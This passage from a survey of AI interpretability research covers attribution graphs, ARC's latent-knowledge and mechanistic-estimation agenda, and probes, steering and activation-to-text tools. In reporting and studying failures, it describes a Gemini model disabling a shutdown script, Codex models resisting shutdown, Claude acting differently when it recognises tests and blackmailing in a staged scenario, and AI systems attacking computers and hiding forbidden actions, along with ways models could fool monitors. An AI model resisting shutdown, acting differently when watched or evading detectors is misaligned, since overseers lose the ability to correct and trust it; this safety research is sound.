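These experiments are good evidence that people can work out some of the intermediate steps in a commercial model's computation, but not that they can do so reliably. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

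The original method also couldn't explain why the model attended to one word instead of another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended it to cover this four months later. By then, Anthropic had released software that let other researchers make attribution graphs for models with public weights (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

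A more serious limitation is that each graph explains only one prompt, while a claim that a model never lies covers every prompt. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) identifies a central obstacle to a more general account, which is that unrelated features appear connected when their directions overlap, as with the readings of −0.5 in the triangle. Researchers can ignore most of these false connections when studying a single prompt, because most features are inactive, but a map of the whole model would contain all of them.

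### Does anyone understand a laptop?

In a 2020 forum discussion, a researcher proposed that before deploying a powerful system, developers should understand its mechanisms well enough to decide whether it was dangerous. A critic doubted that this was achievable. Despite years of computer science training, the critic didn't understand even a laptop that well, though engineers design laptops to be understandable and write textbooks about them.

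The researcher replied that only the developers needed to understand the system, and no single developer needed to understand all of it. Companies that make laptops have people who understand each major part and how the parts fit together. The critic accepted this and dropped the example, but pointed out that companies developed laptops gradually, whereas a trained network is more like a laptop that someone finds already built.

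The critic's better argument was about cost. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years on one image classifier. At $250,000 a year, that is $2.5 million, or about 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train the network. The researcher expected later networks to be much cheaper to study because people would know what to look for. The critic feared that even a hundredfold cost would be prohibitive, and that superhuman systems would use concepts people didn't have. The critic also thought it would be easier to design a training process that avoided dangerous models than to recognise a dangerous one afterwards. Both agreed that the research was worth doing.

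Sparse autoencoders have since weakened the argument that reverse-engineering takes too much work, because they find features automatically and other AI models can label those features. Olah acknowledged that AI assistance might be the only way for interpretability to keep up, but was reluctant to depend on it. If one AI system certifies that another is safe, people have to know whether to trust the first. Automation also doesn't solve the problem of size. A faithful translation of a network into code might have so many interacting parts that no team could understand the whole, even if every part were readable.

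### Can anyone predict an agent without running it?

A 2022 forum essay raised a different objection, based on "computational irreducibility". An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. Some systems seem to have no such shortcut, so the only way to learn what they will do is to let them do it. The essay argued that ecosystems and brains are like this, and that an advanced AI system acting in the world probably will be too. Studying its circuits would then be no better than running it in its environment. People could still use simpler models to make robust predictions of limited scope, as physicists predict a gas's pressure without following each molecule.

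The essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain, as a warning for Anthropic. Olah often likens neural networks to living things, and the essay uses this comparison against him, because biologists can rarely predict in detail what living things will do.

This is a strong objection to predicting everything a model will do, which is part of what Sharkey and colleagues mean by understanding. It is a weaker objection to showing that a model will not do one particular thing. For example, under the earlier rule, which halves an even number but triples an odd one and adds one, nobody knows a quick way to tell how long many starting numbers will take to reach 1. But it is easy to prove that a positive starting number will never lead to a negative one. Nobody knows whether "this model will not deceive us" can be proved as easily, and it could be far harder.

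If the essay is right, testing also has a serious problem, because developers can't safely run a model in a situation where it could really seize power. The essay accepts that detailed understanding may be possible with enough time and computing power, so its argument is partly about whether researchers will have enough time.

### Potts's reply to the sceptics

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers several common objections to the field. One is that more capable models must have explanations too complex to be useful. Potts responds that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't giving up. The comparison is only partly convincing, since nobody designed the mechanisms that training produces. But researchers can record every activation, repeat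 an experiment exactly and change one number at a time, which biologists can't do with a brain. The essay on irreducibility had already discussed this advantage and predicted that it would speed up progress only moderately.

Others cite the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built around human knowledge. They suggest that improvements based on understanding may not last. Potts replies that understanding a network doesn't require adding human knowledge to it. Researchers who studied how models keep track of word order found more scalable methods, which helped models handle much longer texts.

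Potts, a committed defender of interpretability, had the most trouble answering the complaint that it wasn't making AI safer. In August 2025 he still had no success story to cite. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering, people noticed from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to find a circuit. Potts wrote that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on massive behavioural testing in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to fail as the stakes rose.

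### Amodei's target and his forecast

In April 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI, which he called a true "MRI for AI".

The target is best read as an ambition. It can't be judged as a forecast yet, because it had not clearly fallen due by December 2026, and people could disagree about what counts as "reliably" or "most". The two dates are also hard to reconcile, since a tool that reliably found most problems in 2027 would already be close to the one he expected in the 2030s.

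Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, the reliable scan he forecast would arrive three to nine years too late, which is why he described a race. Olah gave no dates in his published expectations.

### Reasons besides safety

Amodei regards many of AI's risks as consequences of opacity, so he had a direct reason to try to remove it. He and others also had reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. Amodei hoped that interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage in industries that need explanations, such as mortgage lending, where the law can require them. He also thought it might help scientists learn from models that predict DNA and protein sequences. It could also help settle whether an AI system has experiences that matter morally. The system's own reports may be unreliable, because developers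 might accidentally train a suffering model to say that it is fine.

Potts values the field for what it could contribute to linguistics and cognitive science. Olah finds neural networks beautiful and thinks they would be worth studying even if safety were less urgent. In 2019 he imagined "microscope AI", which would learn about the world without acting in it. People would read its discoveries from its internals and decide what to do with them. He doubted such systems could compete with AI agents.

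Olah also wanted engineers to use an understanding of how networks work to design them, instead of relying on trial and error. He accepted that this would probably make AI more capable as well as safer. Soares later cited the gain in capability as a reason to stop AI development, whereas Olah was willing to bet that the benefits would outweigh it.

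## Formal explanations that no person needs to read

Olah hoped to turn networks into code that people could read. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doubt that people will ever fully understand a large network. But they think its structure still provides an explanation that an algorithm could use to answer questions that matter for safety, such as how often the network would cause a catastrophe.

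Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate, now leads ARC. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he calls a modern language model a "giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic" and thinks this incomprehensibility is at the root of the alignment problem. He believes networks are far more complex than anything mathematicians and physicists have explained, but not different in kind.

### The stolen diamond

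The Alignment Research Center set out its broader agenda in a report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to tell people what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people can see only through a camera. The system predicts what will happen in the vault, so it may know that a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Developers want to train a "reporter" that uses the system's knowledge to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

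Suppose researchers train the reporter to match human answers. It might become an honest reporter, which reports the system's information about the diamond, or an imitator, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that answer instead.

| What happened | Camera shows | Human answer | Honest reporter | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
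| Thief took the diamond in plain view | Empty vault | No | No | No |
| Thief took the diamond and left a picture | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If all the training examples are like the first two rows, both reporters have the same loss. Adding examples like the third gives the honest reporter a higher loss, because it disagrees with the human's wrong answer. More cameras and better judges would reduce these mistakes, but an advanced system might understand tricks that no judge could detect.

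The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped to solve this by explaining why the system behaves as it does. Normally the camera shows a diamond because there is one in the vault. After the theft, it shows a diamond because of the picture. An algorithm with an explanation of the normal cases might detect that the explanation didn't fit the new case, and raise an alarm. This approach is called mechanistic anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), one ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

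### A new goal in 2025

ARC first needed to define what counts as an explanation. Its researchers settled on heuristic explanations, which are arguments from a network's structure, like proofs, but can also rest on reasonable assumptions. One such assumption is that two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. A heuristic explanation can therefore be wrong. It could also be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm has to use it.

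For years the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had no clear standard for when such an explanation was good enough. In 2025 it adopted one, described in *Competing with sampling*. An algorithm should use a network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling could with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this mechanistic estimation.

### Averaging a billion plus and minus ones

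*A Mike's-Eye View* illustrates the difference with the Liouville function, λ. λ(n) is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So λ(10) is +1, because 10 = 2 × 5, and λ(12) is −1, because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion).

A sampler might pick 10,000 of them at random. The standard error, or typical size of the sampling error, would be about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Suppose 5,100 of the values are +1 and 4,900 are −1, which gives a total of 200:

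sampling estimate = 200 ÷ 10,000 = 0.02

This assumes that the numbers nobody checked resemble the ones in the sample. A structural estimate starts instead from the fact that about half of all numbers have an even number of prime factors, so the average should be close to 0. It then presumes that one value says nothing about the others. Checking 10,000 values therefore corrects only their own small share of the total:

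structural estimate = 200 ÷ 2³⁰ ≈ 0.0000002

If the unchecked values cancel out about as well as coin flips would, the true average will typically be within about 1/√2³⁰ ≈ 0.00003 of this estimate. The structural estimate is then roughly 300 times as accurate as the sampler's. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the reasoning, since answering 0 would have been almost as accurate.

Mathematicians have long known that the values split about evenly. The presumption that they are unrelated isn't strictly true, because doubling a number adds a prime factor and so reverses the sign. But the estimate holds as long as the values cancel about as well as coin flips, which follows from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. An explanation could also include the doubling rule, which would let the algorithm cancel two-thirds of the terms in advance.

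A structural estimate can also be badly wrong. Suppose a function always returns 1, but an algorithm has only an argument that the average should be 0. After checking 100 of the 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, the algorithm would still estimate almost 0, while sampling would give the correct average of 1. ARC's researchers reply that such a regular pattern must have a reason, and that the algorithm would give the correct answer if its explanation included that reason. Christiano notes that many mathematicians share some form of this belief, which Timothy Gowers calls the "no coincidence principle".

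### Why sampling misses rare catastrophes

Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion. Developers who test a million random inputs have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If people then use the model a billion times a day, it will fail about once a day.

*Competing with sampling* gives an example of how structure could help. A separate AI system acts as a catastrophe detector and raises an alarm only if a model's output meets three conditions. Each condition holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is

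10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Measuring this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each one separately, using about 3 million inputs in total.

The calculation depends on that independence. If one hidden plan caused all three conditions at once, the probability could be one in a million, a trillion times higher. ARC therefore wants to break a network into simple pieces that can't "conspire", meaning their errors don't add up in a coordinated way.

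With a good enough estimate, developers could train the model to make catastrophes less likely without ever having seen one. But the estimate would measure only how often the detector raises an alarm, so if a clever model could fool the detector, they would have the stolen diamond problem again.

### Matching sampling at equal cost

ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator which, given a suitable explanation and the computing time of *N* runs of the network, satisfies

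average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ variance of the outputs ÷ *N*

The right-hand side is a sampler's expected squared error after *N* runs. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights. To rule out explanations that just contain the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on a randomly chosen set of related questions.

"Mechanistic" still has no formal definition. Roughly, it means that the estimate must never rely on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. The estimator can, however, check randomly chosen inputs, as in the Liouville example.

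An explanation of a trained network may exist but be too hard to find. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal, and a trained network might be scrambled in this way. ARC therefore wants to build the explanation during training, by recording new structure as each update adds it. If this took as many resources as the training itself, the total would double, which *Competing with sampling* describes as a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

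### What works so far

In *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) first tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small transformers, the type of network used for language models. Methods that used the network's internals did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which favours inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias, did better still. ARC then moved to simpler networks with random weights, as ARC's Jacob Hilton described in a talk, *Low probability estimation*.

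The strongest result so far is for these random networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that never runs the network on an input. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. This is easy for a single neuron. If *z* follows the standard bell curve, the average of max(0, *z*) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without trying any values of *z*. In a whole network, the neurons' activations are related to one another, so the method tracks averages, variances and more complicated relationships called cumulants.

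Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of a fixed depth, their method eventually outperforms sampling as the layers get wider. They also tested it on networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same accuracy, it needed about a thousandth as much arithmetic as sampling with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth as much with four. With eight, its most detailed version began to do worse than sampling. The method often took longer to run even when it needed less arithmetic, because the researchers hadn't optimised the code.

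The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with an error of less than 30 per cent, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. Sampling with that budget would usually produce no such events. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes estimators that ARC researchers have found for random problems other than neural networks, including the chance that a random assignment satisfies a random logic formula.

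A random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no hidden aims to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, is much harder.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made little progress on trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* (January 2026) describes tiny networks trained to find the second-largest number in a list. The researchers worked out from the weights that a 10-parameter network for lists of two numbers would be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, which closely matched its measured error rate. The largest network they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network, which handles lists of ten and is right 95.3 per cent of the time,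 but still couldn't estimate its accuracy as efficiently as sampling could. Later that year, Christiano wrote that explaining these networks would be "a huge milestone".

On 4 December 2026, ARC reported a counterexample to its conjecture that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling, not just match it. The conjecture would have given ARC a precise test to replace the vague word "mechanistic", and AI systems could have searched for estimators that passed it. According to *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026), an internal OpenAI model found the counterexample, which the researchers verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, and the researchers lowered their confidence in that principle only a little. But the work had taken about a person-year,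 and they called it a strategic mistake to spend so much effort on a formal problem that AI would predictably soon be able to solve.

### Objections and replies

In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended three posts by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi on obstacles to finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. Readers of Christiano's 2026 essay raised several more objections.

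Someone asked what use an explanation of a chess program would be if nobody could read it. Christiano replied that people would never learn from it that the program "is not trying to play chess well". But they could use it to estimate the program's chance of winning, and that estimate would fall in games where the program wasn't trying. Similarly, they could estimate the chance that an investigation of some incident would find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should rise sharply if a model began to seize power. Christiano conceded that this would fail if the model could also hide its actions from the investigation.

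Another reader argued that alignment isn't a property of a network's computation, because the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on what people want and what else is happening. Even with a perfect explanation, someone would still have to decide which outcomes count as bad. This is a strong objection to treating mechanistic estimation as a complete solution. *A Mike's-Eye View* says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align AI to. A different reader asked what would ensure that a loss function based on explanations kept its intended meaning. Christiano replied that the hardest part is referring to things that have no good definition. He suggested defining a diamond as whatever causes certain regular patterns in what people observe, but said this was "far from a complete story".

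The same reader asked why a model that learned to game behavioural tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answered that a mechanistic estimate would take into account any plan to behave differently outside training. That would avoid the problem with training against a detector, but only if the estimate stayed accurate for a model under pressure to defeat it. ARC hasn't shown this for any trained network.

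Someone else dismissed the plan as a bet on P = NP, the idea that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano said the two weren't really related. ARC doesn't need to find an explanation for every network anyone might present, since it hopes to follow each network's training from the start. But he thinks finding explanations is the riskier of ARC's two main bets. He considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50 per cent.

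### Why ARC chose a different route, and what it predicts

Christiano sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. At some point people may be unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when an AI assistant points it out, because they can't tell whether to trust the assistant. That would undermine both debate and control. He thinks most alignment work should go into building scientific understanding and doesn't want everyone to abandon existing methods, but he calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan.

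ARC's researchers have more in common with people who study circuits, and use similar methods on the small networks in *AlgZoo*. But they think the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding huge models and too little on fully understanding small ones. They also want methods that can handle larger networks just by using more computation, without a person having to interpret each part.

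Opacity explains ARC's choice more directly than it explains debate, though Christiano also gives a practical reason for starting now. If existing methods fail, he expects people to have months or years to respond, not decades, and to spend much of that time on emergencies, so they would benefit from having a plan ready.

He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If it fails, he thinks there is a significant probability that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months, some time in 2027. In June 2026 ARC launched a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks and allowed any method, including sampling. In the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers wrote that they "strongly expect" the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.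 The second phase used much wider networks, with 1,024 neurons in each of 16 layers, and closed to submissions on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

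## Using a model's internals without fully understanding them

ARC wants explanations complete enough for an algorithm to rely on, even if nobody can read them. Other researchers have given up on completeness and use whatever they can learn from a model's internals. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now picks safety problems that suit its skills and tries the simplest methods first, including some that don't use the model's activations. The researchers answered "Maybe?" to the question of whether this was just giving up. They had given up on complete reverse-engineering, but no longer thought making AI safe required it.

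Their main example came from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before the model's release, its rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests fell to zero. It had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. A five-person team led by Jack Lindsey altered the model's activations to weaken this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Lindsey's team understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet, and the method that worked best was one of the simplest available. The day after the announcement, Nanda began a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with this case. His team wrote in the announcement that its views came from many projects and didn't depend on this one.

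### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that detects one chosen property from a model's activations. To build one for evaluation awareness, researchers might collect some prompts that are obviously tests and others that obviously come from real users. They run the model on each prompt, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. A common kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability:

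score = w · x + c

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, and training gives weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −3. If a new prompt produces activations of 2.5 and 0.5, the score is 5 − 0.5 − 3 = 1.5. The probe gives an 82 per cent probability that the prompt belongs with the tests.

Probes take little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations. Google DeepMind mentions monitoring for misuse as one application. But a probe learns whatever separates its examples. If all the tests were long and all the real prompts short, it might only measure length. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that detects only open admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

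Steering changes the activations instead of just reading them. Researchers write two prompts that are as similar as possible, except that one implies a test and the other implies real use. They record the activations for both and subtract. If the test prompt gives (3, 1) and the other gives (1, 2), the steering vector is

v = (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

While the model works on a new prompt, they subtract some multiple of this vector at the same layer:

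x′ = x − αv

With α set to 1, the earlier activations of (2.5, 0.5) become (0.5, 1.5), and the later layers use the altered values. The probe's score drops from 1.5 to −3.5 and its probability from 82 to 3 per cent, even though nobody had to know what either neuron represents. Researchers often average the difference over many pairs of prompts to remove accidental features of any one pair, but the best vector for Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair.

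Showing that the subtraction did what the researchers intended is harder. The vector might also contain something related to bad behaviour, in which case steering would cause the misconduct instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened with Sonnet but says researchers need to check for it. Lindsey's team also found several vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests but, unlike others, did not lead it to commit blackmail in a staged scenario. So a model's silence about tests is poor evidence that it no longer recognises them. The team couldn't choose the vector that caused the most blackmail, because that would have assumed the result they were testing for.

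Researchers can also remove directions from a model's activations during training. In a project that Nanda's team supervised, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang tried to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. After several failed attempts, they succeeded by removing the directions corresponding to the unwanted concept while the model trained. Yudkowsky's warning about training against a detector may apply here, since the model might learn to represent the concept in a direction that nobody removed.

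### Translating activations into text

Probes and steering vectors require researchers to choose a property in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The "verbalizer" receives an activation vector, which is the list of activations at one point in the model, and writes a description of it. The "reconstructor" sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector:

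activations x → description → rebuilt activations x̂

The goal of training is to minimize the difference between x and x̂. Ordinary gradient descent can't easily do this because descriptions are made of words, which can't be changed by tiny amounts to see how the error responds. The researchers instead use reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely when they lead to good reconstructions.

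For example, suppose a user's message implies that she is a nurse, and the model's activations represent this. If the description omits her job, the reconstructor will probably rebuild that part of the vector badly, so training favours descriptions that mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions revealed traits such as a user's occupation or gender when the model could infer them from context.

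However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. In principle, the two models could develop a private code in which "blue kettle" stands for a safety test, though starting with models that already write ordinary English presumably makes this less likely. A description could also include a false detail without changing the reconstruction error, if the reconstructor ignores it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied, and they checked their main examples with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, even though it hadn't said so.

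An NLA describes what an activation contains but not how earlier layers computed it, so it can't replace a circuit, but it spares people from labelling millions of features. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.

### Proxy tasks

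Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged mostly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell what the improvement meant. Zero error would have been ideal but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable. The researchers had hoped that autoencoders might make any activation readable, but felt that the first six months of work had taught them little about whether this was possible.

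Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now recommends measuring progress with proxy tasks, which use today's models to stand in for goals researchers can't test yet. Success on a good proxy task would convince researchers that they had come closer to the real goal. If the goal is to uncover hidden aims in future AI systems, the proxy task might be to uncover an aim that somebody has planted in a current model. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an exercise like this with researchers who didn't know the planted aim. Nanda's team thinks the exercise was valuable but imperfect. The investigators had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a clever text search could get them much of the way to finding the aim.

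The team got clearer answers about sparse autoencoders by testing them on proxy tasks. They had predicted that a probe built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as signals for whether a model has stored any facts about the person or thing being discussed. The team therefore made them a lower priority but didn't abandon them.

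It also advises trying easy methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. In a companion post, Google DeepMind calls investigating why a model took a harmful action the "science of misalignment", and in this case the researchers didn't need to examine activations to do it. The explanation may not fit every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

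Nanda's team used to think white-box methods were inherently more rigorous, but now thinks that any method can mislead and that rigour comes from trying to prove an explanation wrong.

### Why the two teams changed course

Google DeepMind's researchers were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own. The error in sparse autoencoders showed no sign of disappearing. When researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which made experiments hard to interpret. Existing tools also worked poorly on AI agents, which write long chains of thought and use other software. Models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers could previously only imagine, such as recognising tests. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years. It favoured research that would be useful within two to five years, because it thought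 artificial general intelligence was likely enough to arrive by then.

Google DeepMind describes a network as having some readable structure that drives the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also improve its performance. This partly matches the mess that Soares predicted. But the team says this picture was not decisive, and that it can't rule out full understanding with more time and investment.

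Anthropic's interpretability team had also aimed to understand networks fully. In the update of 3 December 2026, Lindsey writes that over the past year the team had shifted to work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but he gives more weight to the company's current needs. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Anthropic also wants to catch such behaviour as it happens and to predict how training will affect later models. Lindsey also worries that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make black-box monitoring less effective.

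This last reason contrasts with Google DeepMind's position a year earlier, when Nanda's team was pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from a model's written reasoning. The two views are compatible because models changed a great deal in that year. Researchers often don't need to study activations when written reasoning is informative, but they will need white-box tools soon if it is becoming less so.

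The teams also differ about when to use proxy tasks. In 2025 Lindsey told Nanda's team that he found objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. One project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a precise goal before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. They asked practical questions only after that, such as whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate. The Google DeepMind team suggests checking for results after about two weeks. It thinks Lindsey's looser approach works partly because his team has good judgement and is among the first to study each new Claude model, when there is plenty to find.

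Both teams became less hopeful about understanding whole networks soon, but neither concluded that it was impossible. At Google DeepMind, this disappointment was a major reason for the change, along with more interesting models and a possible deadline. At Anthropic, most of the stated reasons concern incidents and monitoring increasingly capable models. Those reasons would still apply if reverse-engineering were going somewhat better, because a company investigating an attack can't wait years for a complete explanation.

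Neither team gave a date by which anyone would fully understand a network. Lindsey's period of 6 to 18 months, from June 2027 to June 2028, describes the kind of research the team prefers and doesn't predict a particular result.

### Should anyone keep the ambitious goal?

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI published a defence of ambitious interpretability. In the discussion below the announcement, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories of mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before inventing them. Ngo thought they would have done worse if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years.

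The examples are somewhat selective, because people remember Newton and Darwin but not everyone whose curiosity led nowhere. Neither man was working to a deadline. The Google DeepMind team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. They want part of the field to continue with it, but they think too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. They present the two-week limit as a time to decide whether to go on.

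Ngo's larger complaint was that much of AI safety no longer tries to solve alignment. He thought practical engineering could reduce the danger but would leave people relying on luck, whereas a scientific theory might let them know in advance that a solution would work. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. He thought methods such as AI control and reading a model's chain of thought could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody could confirm beforehand that they would. Their disagreement matters most if Yudkowsky is right that people will get only one critical try. If the first dangerous systems resemble current models, as Nanda's team expects, researchers can learn a good deal by practising on the models they have now.

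Another participant pointed out that curiosity had also helped create the AI systems everyone was worried about. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, but the field had put this aside to pursue scores that were easier to measure. He worried that safety research would do the same.

If research is judged only by whether an intervention works, researchers may have little reason to pursue explanations that might be useful much later. Lindsey's team steered Sonnet successfully without learning how the model recognises a test, and Google DeepMind classes the project as a use of model internals, not as interpretability. Nanda's team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model answer them. The team's own work on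 refusal supports this.

That is a good way to test an explanation of one behaviour, but it is less suited to Olah's hope of listing all of a model's features so that researchers could rule out deception. Such a list has to be complete, so ambitious research could have few practical results until it was nearly finished. Until then, it could look much the same as a project that will never succeed. Some researchers have become more hopeful. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons in modern models are readable, so researchers can study networks without first untangling them.

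Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has the opposite complaint. He co-wrote the AI Frontiers essay that called mechanistic interpretability misguided, and he had left the field out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems. He welcomed Nanda's openness about the change but thought the disappointment was entirely foreseeable, and he blamed the safety community for being too much in awe of Olah. Nanda's team shares some of his doubts about reverse-engineering but thinks the research produced useful tools and skills. Probes and steering vectors also fit the essay's advice to study patterns across many neurons, so Hendrycks and the team may now disagree on fairly little.

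How many people should move from ambitious to practical work depends partly on how many are doing each. The Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of technical AI safety in 2025, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers worked on reverse-engineering networks. Lindsey's team, whose work Google DeepMind held up as a model, had five people at the time. Those figures don't count everyone in the two camps, since many other people use probes and steering. Google DeepMind admitted it had trouble telling whether ambitious reverse-engineering was overcrowded. It urged interpretability researchers to begin their next project by asking whether it matters for safety and which proxy task would show progress, but it didn't ask for ambitious work to stop.

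## Are the parts of a network readable?

Reverse-engineering a network starts with choosing which parts to study. Individual neurons were the obvious choice, but in 2023 they looked very hard to interpret. Cammarata had started a project at OpenAI to explain neurons automatically, and by its most generous measure about 1.7 per cent of them were interpretable. The same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had a rater score neurons from a small one-layer language model for interpretability, out of 14. The median score was 0, which meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron did.

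A low score can mean that a neuron responds to a jumble of unrelated things or that the method for explaining it is poor. Most researchers attributed low scores to the neurons. As late as October 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* reported a consensus that researchers had to stop treating the neuron as the unit of explanation. That month Cammarata published an essay arguing that the consensus was wrong.

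### A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition

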